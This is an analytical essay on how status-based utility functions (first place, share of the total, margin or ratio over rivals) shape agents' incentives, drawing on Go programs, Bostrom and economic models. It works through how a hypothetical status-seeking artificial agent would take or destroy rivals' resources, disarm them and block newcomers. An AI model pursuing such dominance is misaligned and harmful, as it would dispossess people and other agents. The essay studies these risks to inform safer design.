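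KataGo is still under development, and its training site reported in September 2026 that the project had moved to transformer networks. People now mainly use handicaps to make their games against such programs competitive. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match that year in which Shin, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time.

Under the example settings in *gtp_example.cfg*, KataGo cuts its search to 40% of the usual effort when its estimated chance of winning is above 95%. The stated reason is to play faster for human opponents. The programmers chose this rule for positions where the program hardly needs a full search, and it is not part of the utility function.

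### A certain lead

In the running example, A holds 50 units, B 30 and C 20. If A is sure of staying ahead, it is like AlphaGo late in a won game, and the 19 units it holds beyond the 31 it needs for first place have no value to it.

First-place utility gives A no reason to be modest once first place is secure, because giving the surplus away, burning it and taking 10 more from B are all equally good. Some other feature of the agent has to decide between them. In AlphaGo that feature was habit, and in KataGo it is a preference for points. Any second preference can break the tie, even one too weak to affect A's choices while first place was in doubt. If A slightly prefers tidy borders or large reserves, that preference determines what it does with the whole surplus, so how harmless a satiated agent is depends on its tie-breakers.

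### An uncertain lead

A will rarely be that sure. B may have hidden reserves, or A may have miscounted its own. Let m be A's estimate of its lead over B, and suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Leaving C aside, the chance that A really is first is

Φ(m/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. If σ is 10, A's lead of 20 is two standard deviations and its chance of being first is 0.977. The five events of the running example, which were all the same to an agent certain of its lead, now differ.

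| Event | A's lead over its best rival | Chance that A is first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 0.97725 | |
| A makes 10 | 30 | 0.99865 | 0.0214 |
| A takes 10 from B | 40 | 0.99997 | 0.0227 |
| A destroys 10 of B's | 30 | 0.99865 | 0.0214 |
| Everyone's holdings double | 40 | 0.99997 | 0.0227 |
| Everyone gains 10 | 20 | 0.97725 | 0 |

(When B falls level with C, A has two equally close rivals to worry about, so its true chance in those rows is slightly lower. The row for doubling assumes that errors stay the same size. If they double too, A gains nothing.)

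A is now indifferent between making 10 units and destroying 10 of B's, and it prefers taking 10 from B to either. It behaves much like an agent that wants a wide margin, except that it values extra lead much less as its lead grows. At a lead of m, the value of one more unit is proportional to e^(−m²/2σ²), which never reaches zero but is about 400 times smaller at four standard deviations than at two.

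Besides taking more, A could raise m/σ by lowering σ. If A inspected B's accounts and cut its uncertainty from 10 to 5, its existing lead of 20 would become four standard deviations, and its chance of being first would rise to 0.99997 without anybody losing a unit. An agent that wants only first place might therefore accept audits and treaties that an agent that wanted a larger lead would not.

The weak point is that σ is also an estimate. AlphaGo's 70% estimate at move 79 was badly wrong, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that later superhuman programs, including KataGo and SAI, share a blind spot that a particular kind of attack exploits. A contributor to the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* argued that extra points could serve as a buffer against such blind spots, and might be worth more than the tiny loss in estimated winning chances from playing for them.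 The same reasoning gives A a motive to keep building its lead after it calculates that it should stop. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows, the value of extra lead falls more slowly than the formula suggests.

### Staying first

Nobody can overtake the winner of a Go game after the final count, but contests for wealth, territory or computing power have no final count. An agent that wants to be first in such a contest has to want to stay first for some length of time, and small risks of being overtaken add up. If the risk is 1% in each period, the chance of staying first for 100 periods is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises that chance to about 90%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to about 99%.

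Whether the agent's desire for first place can be satisfied depends on how it values time. If it wants only to last 100 periods, its utility is at most 1, and each tenfold cut in risk adds less than the one before. Suppose instead that every period in first place is worth 1, with no end date, no discounting of the future and no way back once it loses its place. With a 1% risk of losing first place each period, it can expect another 99 periods at the top. At 0.1% it can expect 999, and at 0.01% it can expect 9,999. Each tenfold cut now adds more than the one before, so a desire that seems satiable in a single period is unbounded over time.

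Either way, A has a reason to act against its rivals long after it has passed them. It needs B and C to be unable to catch up, so their capacity to grow matters more than what they hold now. If B has 30 units and can't gain more, it is less of a threat than C with 20 units that double every year. A might disarm C or cut off its supplies and leave B's wealth alone. A also has to consider agents who don't exist yet, since a newcomer could join the reference group and overtake everyone. Preventing new rivals may require control over far more than the resource being compared.

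These motives make A dangerous without making it want everything. If B and C could bind themselves never to overtake it, A would have no further use for their holdings. But a promise would be enough only if A judged it to be as reliable as disarmament.

### How much certainty is enough?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but if no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks. The same argument applies directly to A, which wants first place and can always make itself a little safer.

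The usual reply is that any drawback to gaining more resources will stop the agent. Bostrom's argument allows for this, since it assumes that the extra resources have no relevant drawback. The formula for an uncertain lead shows how small a drawback is enough. Let σ be 10 again, and suppose that each further unit of lead lowers A's utility by 0.0001, or one ten-thousandth of the value of first place, through effort or risk. A stops at a lead of about 35, when one more unit would add less utility than it takes away. If A builds this lead by taking from whichever rival is richer, it ends up with 57 of the 100 units, close to where it started.

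If the cost per unit is a million times smaller, A stops at a lead of about 63, with 75 of the 100 units. That is a modest increase for so large a change in cost, and far short of everything, but a share that large would still worry B and C.

The reply is weaker for a pure status-seeker than for a person, because A is deterred only by losing something it values. Someone who wants to be first but also wants leisure, friends or a clear conscience will give up on the last fraction of a percent almost at once. An agent whose utility depends only on being first has no such competing values. It gives no weight to harming B and C, or to its own effort, unless that effort could have made its position safer in some other way. It would hold back only if the next precaution might backfire, for instance by provoking B and C to join forces. Starting from a 97.7% chance of being first, A has at most 2.3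 percentage points to gain in a single period, so it would reject any plan that carried a greater risk than that. But over 100 periods with a 1% risk of losing first place in each, it has 63 percentage points to gain, and a much riskier plan can be worth trying.

One could instead give A a threshold, so that any plan with at least a 99% chance of keeping it first counts as good enough. Once A met the threshold, it would gain nothing from more safety. But seizing everything might also meet the threshold, and A would have no reason to prefer a gentler plan that did the same. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raised this objection to agents that settle for "good enough". Like the Go program that is sure to win, A would be indifferent among the plans that meet the threshold, so its choice would depend on how it breaks ties.

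## Share of the total: fairness models and market-share contracts

Share utility keeps rising until nobody else owns anything. In a well-known economic model, people care about their share but don't want the whole.

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000) built the model in *ERC* (short for equity, reciprocity and competition) to explain how people behave in laboratory bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but Cooper and Kagel (2013) report in *Other-Regarding Preferences* that responders often reject small shares, and that proposers in developed economies typically offer 40% to 50%. In the dictator game, the second player can't refuse, and some first players still give money away.

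In ERC, a person's utility depends on their own payoff and their share of the total payoff. For a given share, more money is never worse. For a given amount of money, utility is highest when the share is 1/n, where n is the number of players, and falls as the share moves away from 1/n in either direction. A responder offered a small share may therefore give up money to end up level with the proposer, and a dictator who could keep everything may give some away.

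### From a fair share to the whole

In the running example A holds 50 units, B 30 and C 20. Let A's utility be

x/100 − 6(s − 1/3)²,

where x is its holdings, s is its share of the total and the 6 is an invented weight. Suppose A can move units between itself and the others at no cost. Its utility is highest at a share of 5/12, so it gives away about 8 units and stops. It doesn't go all the way to a third, because the penalty is flat near its lowest point and the last units given away would cost more than they were worth. For this reason ERC predicts no exactly equal splits in the dictator game, as Cooper and Kagel point out, although a good many people choose them.

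If we replace the penalty with a term that rises with s, A takes all 50 units that B and C hold. B and C would want a larger share under either formula, because each has less than a third. The two formulas lead to opposite actions only for an agent that already has more than its fair share.

In Engelmann and Strobel's *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, few students in Berlin chose the largest share of the total when it earned them no extra money. Each chose among three ways of paying a group of three people, and the chooser received 5.6 marks under all three. The smallest total, 17.6 marks, gave the chooser the largest share, 31.8%. Of 68 students, 4 picked it and 57 picked the largest total, which also gave the most to the poorest person. When Engelmann and Strobel widened the range of shares, 2 of 30 picked the smallest total.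 The students chose before they knew which of the three roles they would have, which may have made them more generous. One student wrote that he wanted to maximise his own share.

People do destroy each other's money, but in the clearest cases they do so when they are behind. In an experiment in *Preferences over Consumption and Status* (Vostroknutov 2007), subjects played a game of skill and could then subtract money from one another. They subtracted so much from those who had won more that the group lost nearly half of its total winnings. ERC can explain this envy without any desire for dominance.

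Other results suggest that the share of the total is the wrong comparison for people. Cooper and Kagel describe a three-player ultimatum game, run by Kagel and Wolfe, in which a bystander received a consolation prize if the responder rejected the offer. Responders who rejected got nothing while the bystander got something, so under ERC they should have accepted any positive offer. They rejected between 15% and 22% of offers, about as many as when there was no prize. They seem to have been angry with the proposer rather than concerned about their share. A share term that keeps rising to 1 is therefore a poor description of most people, but it is easy to write into an artificial agent.

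*Experimental Evidence and New Theories* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) discusses a version of the ultimatum game in which rejection cuts both payoffs to a tenth instead of to nothing. The shares stay the same, so an ERC responder, who also values money, accepts every offer. A responder who cared only about share would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting, even though rejecting destroys ninety per cent of the money.

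When the total is zero, ERC counts everyone's share as 1/n. Under this rule B and C, who each have less than a third, would prefer that everyone lost everything. Assigning a ruined agent a share of zero instead removes this preference, so the choice of rule matters when building a share-seeker.

### Making, taking and destroying

From here on, let A's utility be its share alone, s = x/T, where T is the total of everyone's holdings. A can raise its share by making units, by destroying a rival's or by taking them. For small amounts, the gains per unit are:

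- making: (T − x)/T² = (1 − s)/T, because x and T both rise,
- destroying: x/T² = s/T, because only T falls,
- taking: 1/T, because x rises and T stays the same.

Taking a unit from someone else raises an agent's share by as much as the gains from making a unit and destroying someone else's unit added together. As the agent's share grows, making a unit adds less to it and destroying one adds more. The next table shows the gain from the first unit, in percentage points of share, when the total is 100.

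| A's share | Making | Destroying | Taking | Destroying compared with making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | one-ninth |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | equal |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 9 times |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 99 times |

A small agent that wants a larger share will mostly produce, because its rivals hold so much that the loss of one of their units would barely raise its share. Once the agent holds 90% of the total, producing more hardly changes its share, which falls short of 100% only because of the few units its rivals still hold.

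Burning one of its own units lowers A's share by about as much as making one would raise it. If A has 90 units and its rivals have 10, it would burn up to nine of its own to destroy one of theirs. Burning exactly nine would leave its share unchanged at 90%, with 81 units out of 90. The same rate holds for larger amounts, because A's share depends only on the ratio of its holdings to its rivals' combined holdings. A would even burn 89 of its own units to destroy all 10 of theirs, which would leave it with a single unit and 100% of the total.

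Here are the five events of the running example again.

| Event | A's holdings | Total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| A makes 10 | 60 | 110 | 0.545 |
| A takes 10 from B | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| A destroys 10 of B's | 50 | 90 | 0.556 |
| Everyone's holdings double | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Everyone gains 10 | 60 | 130 | 0.46 |

Making and destroying are equally good for the first unit, but destroying is better once A has more than half. Doubling everything does not benefit A. The last event makes A worse off, even though it has 20% more than before and still leads B by 20 units. To prevent it, A would give up the 10 units it stood to gain and burn up to 7 of those it already had.

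A's share is the same whether it takes units from B or from C, and whether or not B and C merge. If they merged, they would hold 50 between them and A would no longer be alone in first place. An agent that wanted only to be alone in first place would lose the one thing it wanted, while a share-seeker would mind only if the merger made its rivals' units harder to get.

When A takes units from a fixed total, the last unit adds as much to its share as the first. At 90%, everything that is left is worth only 0.1, one-ninth of what A already has, but each unit still adds 0.01. An agent unsure of its lead stopped at 57 units when each further unit of lead took 0.0001 in effort or risk. With the same effort or risk for each unit it takes, a share-seeker goes on until it has all 100. It would stop early only if taking its rivals' last units required at least a hundred times as much effort or risk.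 If it could only make new units rather than take them from rivals, it would stop at about 657, with 93% of the total.

These incentives also depend on what the total T includes. If T includes only units that somebody already owns, claiming an unowned unit adds (1 − s)/T to the agent's share, just as making a new one does. If T includes unowned units too, claiming one adds 1/T, which is ten times as much for an agent that holds 90% of T. An agent that wants a large share of owned land may therefore see little point in settling an empty island, while one that wants a large share of all land has a stronger reason to settle it.

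### Outgrowing the others

A share can also rise while everybody gets richer. If A's holdings grow at a rate g and its rivals' combined holdings at a rate r, A's share changes at the rate

s(1 − s)(g − r).

Suppose A starts with 50 of 100 units and grows by 5% a year, while B and C hold the other 50 and grow by 3%. A's share reaches 90% after about 114 years. By then B and C hold about 1,450 units between them, 29 times what they had at the start. A could reach the same share at once by taking 40 of their original 50 units, which would leave them with 10. A values the two outcomes equally, apart from the wait, so one can tell little from a large share alone about how the other agents have fared.

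Growth becomes a slower way to gain share as A approaches 100%. A needs about another 125 years to get from 90% to 99%, and it never reaches 100% as long as its rivals have anything. The formula also depends only on the difference between the two growth rates, so cutting the rivals' growth by one percentage point raises A's share as much as increasing its own growth by one point. If A can invent a better machine with fewer resources than it needs to sabotage theirs, it will invent first, but its utility doesn't favor invention over sabotage.

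### Managers paid for market share

Companies use a weaker form of share utility when they pay managers for market share. *Organizational design* (2010) classes such targets as competitor-oriented pay, since a manager's result also depends on other firms' sales. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd gave a reason in 1987 why owners who want profit would pay managers for something other than profit.

In their model, as Bloomfield describes it, two firms sell the same product, and each has an owner who wants profit and a manager who does what the contract rewards. The owners first decide how much weight the contracts put on profit and on revenue. The managers then see both contracts and choose how much to produce. A manager rewarded for revenue will produce more than the most profitable amount, and the rival, expecting lower prices, will produce less. An owner can therefore gain by rewarding revenue.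 But when both owners do this, their firms produce so much that both earn less than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, replaced revenue with market share, so that the manager maximises

profit + γ × market share,

where the owner chooses γ. Take a market in which the price is 100 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. The results, with each owner choosing the weights that bring in the most profit given the other's choice, are as follows.

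| What both managers maximise | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 30 | 40 | 900 | 50% |
| Profit and market share | 34.8 | 30.4 | 710 | 50% |
| Profit and revenue | 36 | 28 | 648 | 50% |

Neither firm gains share, because both are trying to, but buyers benefit. Ritz calculates that consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, minus what they do pay) is 34.6% higher with market-share contracts, and 44.0% higher with revenue contracts, than with managers who maximise profit.

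An owner who didn't offer a market-share contract when the rival did would earn even less. If only one manager in this example has such a contract, that firm produces 45 units, gets two-thirds of the market and earns 1,013, while the other earns 506. When both managers have one, the γ the owners choose makes a percentage point of market share worth as much to the manager as about 20 in profit, or nearly 3% of the firm's profit.

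Ritz found that market-share contracts cause less fierce competition than revenue contracts, even though they compare a firm directly with its rivals. Near the outcome in the table, if the rival added 10 units of output, a manager with a revenue contract would cut output by about 5 units, while one with a market-share contract would cut it by only about 4. Because the manager with the market-share contract yields less, the rival's owner has less reason to reward aggression. When demand is a straight line, as it is here, a firm with a market-share contract gets about 56% of the market against a firm with a revenue contract. Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn independently reached the same ranking in *A note on strategic delegation*, with profits higher under market-share pay than under sales pay, but lower than with neither.

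These results apply to managers who choose quantities. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, showed that when managers set prices instead, owners choose incentives that bring the firms closer to collusion, since a firm known to charge more encourages its rival to do the same. Jansen and colleagues report that their results for market-share pay are similar under price and quantity competition, so the direction of the effect depends on the details of the contract as well as on how firms compete.

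### What firms do

Ritz quotes documents that General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch sent to shareholders in 2004, all of which list market share among the factors that determined executives' pay. In June 2005, General Motors' discounts to American buyers averaged $7,032 a vehicle, compared with Toyota's $4,022, while several carmakers earned little or nothing on their sales. Ritz attributes the low profits to managers' incentives. That is plausible, but carmakers were also running their factories at high output, which would have put downward pressure on prices anyway, and Ritz concedes that the examples are selective. Ivars, citing more recent research (up to 2023), claims that firms tie a significant part of performance pay to relative or market-based measures.

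It is harder to show that owners write these contracts to influence rivals. The theory requires rivals to know about the contract, because a secret incentive gives them no reason to produce less. Consistent with this, Bloomfield found that firms adjusted their production in response to rivals' disclosed revenue-based pay, but found no similar evidence for undisclosed contracts. The earlier *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) did not confirm the predictions of a related model, although most firms did seem to reward managers for sales. Bloomfield's evidence concerns revenue, so the case that market-share pay works this way still rests mainly on theory and on the documents Ritz collected.

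A contract also has to be hard to change. If an owner can quietly renegotiate it after the rival has cut its output, the rival has no reason to believe the threat. Ritz thinks theorists have largely answered the worry about secrecy, but regards the assumption that nobody renegotiates as crucial.

### Where the analogy fails

In these models, the manager wants pay and the owner wants profit, and both value market share only as a means to those ends. If there were no rival left to influence, the owner would set γ to zero. The owner could also rewrite the contract for the following year after finding that it was losing money. An agent that values share for its own sake has nobody above it with a different goal who could make such changes, unless somebody else controls what it wants.

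The manager's contract also gives some weight to profit, which limits output. In the example, a manager who cared only about market share would never stop increasing output, even after the two firms' combined output passed 90 and the price no longer covered the cost, because each extra unit would still add a little share. A real firm would run out of money, but a manager who valued share for its own sake would care about that only because an insolvent firm loses its share.

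The two also differ in the actions they can take. A manager in Ritz's model can only choose how much to produce, which is why the contest for share benefits buyers. Burning down a rival's factory would also raise market share, and it would raise a dominant firm's share more than building another factory of the same size. Managers don't do this, because it is a crime and they have other things to lose. The market-share models therefore cover only share-seeking through production, which matters least to an agent with 90% of the total.

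*The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) comes closer to modelling a terminal desire. Some of its players care about both their own payoff and its ratio to the average, which equals their share of the total multiplied by the number of players. Their utility keeps rising with this ratio, even past equality. In a wide class of games, these players earn more money than those who care only about money, even though they are willing to give some up to hurt others. This can happen, for example, when two firms have the same costs but only one also wants share. That firm produces more, and its rival responds by producing less. Since both sell at the same price, the larger producer earns the larger profit. If both firms want share, they are back in the prisoner's dilemma and both earn less. But a lone share-seeker among agents who want only money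 may grow rich enough that destroying others' wealth raises its share more than creating its own.

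## Margin of superiority: differences and ratios

An agent that wants the widest possible lead over its best rival adds 1 to that lead by making a unit, 1 by destroying one of the runner-up's units, and 2 by taking one of them. Making and destroying are therefore always equally valuable to it, whereas a share-seeker gains more from destroying than from making once it holds over half of the total. No lead satisfies the agent, because a larger one is always better.

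The table applies this measure to the running example, in which A starts with 50 units, B with 30 and C with 20. It also gives A's lead over its rivals' average and the ratio of A's holdings to those of its best rival.

| Event | Lead over best rival | Lead over rivals' average | Ratio to best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 25 | 1.67 |
| A makes 10 | 30 | 35 | 2.00 |
| A takes 10 from B | 40 | 40 | 3.00 |
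| A destroys 10 of B's | 30 | 30 | 2.50 |
| Everyone's holdings double | 40 | 50 | 1.67 |
| Everyone gains 10 | 20 | 25 | 1.50 |

If A leads B by 10 units, doubling everyone's holdings widens the lead as much as taking 10 units from B does, without changing A's share. Equal gains for everyone leave the lead unchanged, whereas a share-seeker would accept a loss to prevent them. A margin-seeker is therefore less likely to come into conflict with others while everyone is getting richer.

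The two agents would also respond differently to disarmament treaties. If A, B and C each gave up 10 units, A's lead would stay at 20 and its share would rise from 50% to 57%, so a margin-seeker could accept the treaty and a share-seeker would welcome it. If each gave up half its units, A's lead would fall to 10 and its share would stay the same, so a margin-seeker would refuse and a share-seeker would have no objection.

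### The runner-up as a target

A's lead depends only on A's own holdings and the runner-up's. Destroying C's units therefore adds nothing, and taking one from C adds 1, the same as making one. Once B has fallen to 20, level with C, A can lower the runner-up's total further only by reducing both rivals' holdings. Taking one unit from each widens the lead by 3, or 1.5 per unit, while destroying one from each widens it by only 0.5 per unit. Against ten rivals level with one another, each destroyed unit adds 0.1 on average, so A gains far more by making units.

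A also cares how its rivals' holdings are divided. If B gave 5 units to C, A's lead would grow to 25 without A gaining anything. If B split into two agents with 15 each, the lead would grow to 30, which is as good for A as making 10 units. If B and C merged, the lead would disappear. Such an agent has a standing motive to break up its strongest rival and prevent alliances among the others.

An agent that measures its lead from its rivals' average has no motive to move units among them, since that leaves the average unchanged. Destroying any rival's unit increases the lead by one divided by the number of rivals, which is 0.5 in the example and 0.001 among a thousand rivals. In a large group, using the average therefore removes most of the reason to destroy rivals' units, but not the reason to take them, because taking a unit still adds slightly more to the lead than making one.

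### Limited worlds and growing ones

If the total stays at 100, A's lead and share both peak when A owns everything, which gives it a lead of 100. With a single rival, if A's share is s, its lead is 100(2s − 1). This is the same utility on a different scale, so an agent that wants a larger lead and one that wants a larger share make the same choices, even among gambles.

Growth affects share and margin differently. Suppose A has 99 units and its only rival has 1. If A grows to 999 and the rival stays at 1, A's share rises by 0.009 and its margin rises by 900. If A seeks share, it can never gain more than 0.01, and it can gain all of that by taking the rival's last unit. If A seeks margin, taking that unit adds 2 to its margin, the same as making two new units. If a new unit is always worth more to a margin-seeker than what it gives up to make one, it will keep making units until it runs out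 of materials, long after its rivals have become negligible.

John Maynard Keynes gave a different reason for insatiability in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He separated absolute needs from needs that come from the desire to feel superior to others, and thought that the second kind might have no limit because "the higher the general level, the higher still they are". This explains why people are never satisfied when their rivals are also rising. It doesn't apply to an agent that has 99 of 100 units and whose rivals are not rising, which keeps expanding because of the shape of its utility function.

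*Growth, Stagnation and Status Preference* (Murota and Ono, 2008) turns Keynes's idea into a model of an economy. Its households are identical, and each cares how far its consumption, capital and money exceed the social average. In an ordinary growth model, households stop adding capital, such as machines and buildings, when one more unit yields too little to justify delaying consumption. If the households in this model care enough about their lead in capital, they never stop. The return on capital falls toward zero and consumption settles at a constant level, so all further output goes into more capital, but no household gets ahead because they all add capital at the same rate.

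If the households care most about their lead in money, the economy can stagnate instead, with lasting unemployment, because nobody can be hired to produce money. Likewise, what a margin-seeker does after beating its rivals depends on the resource it compares. It can build more computing power, but on a fully settled island it can gain land only by taking it from others.

Measuring status by difference is essential to such results, as Ono and Yamada (2012), in *Difference or Ratio*, showed with a similar model. Suppose everyone holds the average amount. If that is 50, one more unit raises a household's ratio to the average by 0.02, and if it is 5,000, by only 0.0002. The same unit raises the difference by 1 in either case. Under the ratio, the status value of another unit therefore fades as the economy gets richer, and households spend enough to keep everyone employed. Under the difference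 it doesn't fade, so the desire to accumulate can outweigh the desire to consume forever. (The difference form also fitted a survey of Japanese respondents better.)

In Michaillat and Saez (2019), *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function*, utility rises with the gap between a household's wealth and the average, but by less and less as the gap widens. The gap is always zero because the households are identical, but each would still gain utility from getting slightly ahead. This gain acts as a return on savings in addition to interest. When all the households try to save more than their neighbours, the economy contracts and they end up saving the same amount.

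These models describe races between equals, so we can learn little from them about an agent whose lead is already large. When an agent's rivals hold almost nothing, its lead nearly equals its holdings, and it behaves much like an agent that values wealth for its own sake. Ma and Toda (2026), in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, worked out how such an agent divides its resources between consuming and accumulating.

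In this model, the value of one more unit of consumption is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption, and the value of one more unit of wealth is proportional to w^(−δ), where w is wealth. If δ is smaller than γ, the desire for wealth fades more slowly than the desire to consume, and the fraction of wealth that the agent consumes shrinks toward zero as the agent gets richer. Under mild further conditions, consumption grows in proportion to w^(δ/γ). With δ at 1 and γ at 2, an agent that becomes a hundred times richer consumes only ten times as much. If δ is larger than γ, the desire for wealth stops affecting the fraction consumed once the agent is rich enough.

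The theorem requires δ to be above zero, so it doesn't cover plain margin utility, for which every unit of lead is worth the same, but the effect should be even stronger there. In an example where Ma and Toda add a linear term to the utility of wealth, consumption never rises above a fixed amount, however rich the agent becomes. An agent that wants a wide lead may give its other interests a smaller and smaller fraction of what it has, whereas one that wants only first place soon finishes its precautions and turns to whatever else it values.

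### How the value of a lead changes as it grows

Whether a leader speeds up or relaxes as its rivals fall behind depends on whether the next unit of lead is worth more or less than the last. Clark and Oswald (1998), in *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings*, showed this with a general model of comparison. A person chooses how much to do of something, a, while others do a* on average. The person's utility is

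s·v(a − a*) + (1 − s)·u(a) − c(a),

where v is the value of being ahead, u is the value of the activity itself, c is its cost and s is the weight on status.

Suppose the others do more, so that the person's lead shrinks. If v is concave, the next unit of lead is now worth more, and the person responds by doing more too. If v is a straight line, the next unit is worth the same, and the person ignores the change. If v is convex, the next unit is worth less, and the person does less. In explaining conformity, Clark and Oswald reached the surprising result that people who want to outdo others can end up copying them.

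The same reasoning applies when rivals collapse. Suppose B is A's only rival and A chooses how much to hold. When A holds x, one more unit costs x/1000, so each unit costs more than the last. A stops when the next unit would cost as much as it is worth. The next table gives three ways of valuing a lead of L, each chosen so that A holds 50 when B holds 30.

| Shape of v | Value of one more unit of lead | A's holdings when B has 30 | when B has 35 | when B has 0 |
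|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 1/L | 50 | 53.6 | 31.6 |
| Straight line | 0.05 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Convex | 0.04 + L/2000 | 50 | 45 | 80 |

When B loses everything, the concave agent lets its holdings shrink by more than a third and still has a wider lead than before. The straight-line agent keeps its holdings the same, and the convex agent expands to 80. A designer who wanted a leader to scale back after winning would therefore choose a concave v. The designer could also cap v, as KataGo's score term does, but the cap matters less here than how quickly the curve flattens.

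Concavity restrains an agent only when expansion has a cost. If each unit cost 0.05, the concave agent would stay exactly 20 units ahead of B, whether B grew or shrank. If units cost nothing, it would expand without limit, like the others, because the marginal value of its lead, 1/L, never reaches zero.

For ratios, Clark and Oswald find that people follow others if v is more sharply curved than the logarithm and do the opposite if it is less curved. If v is the logarithm, a change in what others do gives a person no reason to change course, because log(a/a*) equals log a minus log a*, and the change only adds or subtracts a constant. Plain ratio utility isn't curved at all, so it belongs to the second case. If B falls from 30 units to 3, each unit that A makes adds ten times as much to the ratio as before, so A has most reason to expand when its rival is weakest.

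Ratios also stay the same when everyone's holdings are multiplied by the same factor. A flat tax on A and B would leave the ratio between their holdings unchanged, so it wouldn't discourage A from working to raise it. But the tax would shrink A's lead in units, and in the straight-line case it would make each unit of effort less worthwhile.

### The ratio and the share

With one rival, the ratio r and the share s rank risk-free outcomes in the same order, because s = r/(1 + r), which rises whenever r rises. A ratio-seeker would therefore sacrifice its own units to destroy its rival's in the same cases as a share-seeker. With several rivals, the two measures can rank outcomes differently. If B gave 5 units to C in the running example, A's share would stay at 50% while its ratio to the best rival rose from 1.67 to 2.

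The ratio has no ceiling even when the total is fixed. Suppose A and one rival hold 100 units between them. A's ratio is 9 when the rival has 10 units, 99 when it has 1 and 999 when it has 0.1. Over the same range, A's share rises only from 0.9 to 0.999. Once the rival is down to one unit, a share-seeker can gain at most another 0.01, but a ratio-seeker can keep raising the ratio without limit by taking more of that unit.

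This changes which gambles A accepts. Suppose A holds 90 of the 100 units and can toss a coin, ending with 99 if it wins and nothing if it loses. A share-seeker refuses because its expected share would fall from 0.9 to 0.495, but a ratio-seeker accepts because its expected ratio would rise from 9 to 49.5. The ratio-seeker would accept any chance of winning above 9.1%, while the share-seeker would need more than 90.9%. An agent that wanted the largest lead in units would also need more than 90.9%, since the total is fixed and there is only one rival.

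An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the ratio would refuse any gamble that could leave it with nothing, however good the odds, because the logarithm falls without limit as its holdings approach zero. Yet it ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as the plain ratio-seeker and the share-seeker. An observer who saw the three agents choose only among safe options could not tell which of them would stake everything on a one-in-ten chance.

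A programmer might try to limit the ratio by adding a constant to the denominator, making utility x/(m + 1). The function then stays finite when the rival has nothing, and with a total of 100 it can't exceed 100. But this raises the lowest acceptable chance of winning only from about 9% to 17%, because most of the reward still comes from the rival losing its last few units.

### When everyone wants a lead

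So far only A has cared about its lead. If its rivals care about theirs too, each agent's risks and spending affect everyone else's choices.

*Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria* (Lacker and Zariphopoulou, 2017) models fund managers who divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one. Each manager subtracts a fraction θ of the group's average wealth from their own and cares about what remains. θ ranges from 0, where managers ignore one another, to 1, where they care only about their lead over the average. When all of them trade the same stock and have the same θ and risk tolerance, each invests 1/(1 − θ) times as much in the stock as they would without competition, which is twice as much when θ is 0.5 and ten times as much when it is 0.9.

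Holding the stock is less risky for a competitive manager when the others hold it too, because a crash would hit everybody and leave the gaps small. At θ = 1, only the amount a manager holds above the average puts their lead at risk. Since the stock is expected to rise, each manager wants to hold more than the average. They can't all do so, and Lacker and Zariphopoulou prove that no equilibrium with constant holdings exists.

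In this model, competition over differences always increases risky investment, but competition over ratios can increase or decrease it, with logarithmic utility again the dividing line. In the single-stock case, managers who are less risk-tolerant than someone with logarithmic utility invest more in the stock when they compete over ratios, while those who are more risk-tolerant invest less.

Caring about gaps also changes how people respond to inequality. In the rank model in *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004), people divide their income between visible goods and everything else, and their status is their rank in visible spending. When incomes are close together, a person can overtake many others by spending a little more, so everyone has to spend heavily to keep their place. In the model, this makes the poor worse off in a more equal society.

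Hopkins reversed this result in *Cardinal Sins* by replacing rank with the average distance to the people above and below. An extra unit of spending now brings a person closer to everyone above them, whether or not it overtakes anyone, so crowding no longer drives the competition. If people compare themselves only with those above them, and incomes become more unequal while the average stays the same, the rich spend more and the effect on the poor's spending is ambiguous. People at most income levels, possibly all, are worse off, mainly because the gaps are wider rather than because they spend wastefully to keep up.

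The models also differ in whom a rise in top incomes affects. Under rank, a person's spending depends only on the incomes below theirs, so nobody further down reacts when the rich get richer. Under Hopkins's measure, if people compare themselves with those richer than them, the extra spending at the top leads everyone below to spend more. All but the very rich are worse off, including some whose own incomes rose. Similarly, A's growth gives its rivals a reason to expand if they care about the gap, but they may ignore that growth once A is out of reach if they care only about their rank.

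The reversal depends on whom people compare themselves with. If they enjoy their distance from those below and ignore those above, the results are almost the same as in the rank model. If they compare themselves with the average, inequality has no effect unless the average changes. In an example Hopkins solves completely, a weight of one-half on status makes each person's visible spending equal to half their income plus a tenth of the average income. Someone with an income of 30 spends 21 when the average is 60. If only the rich get richer and the average rises to 90, that person spends 24 and has 3 less for everything else.

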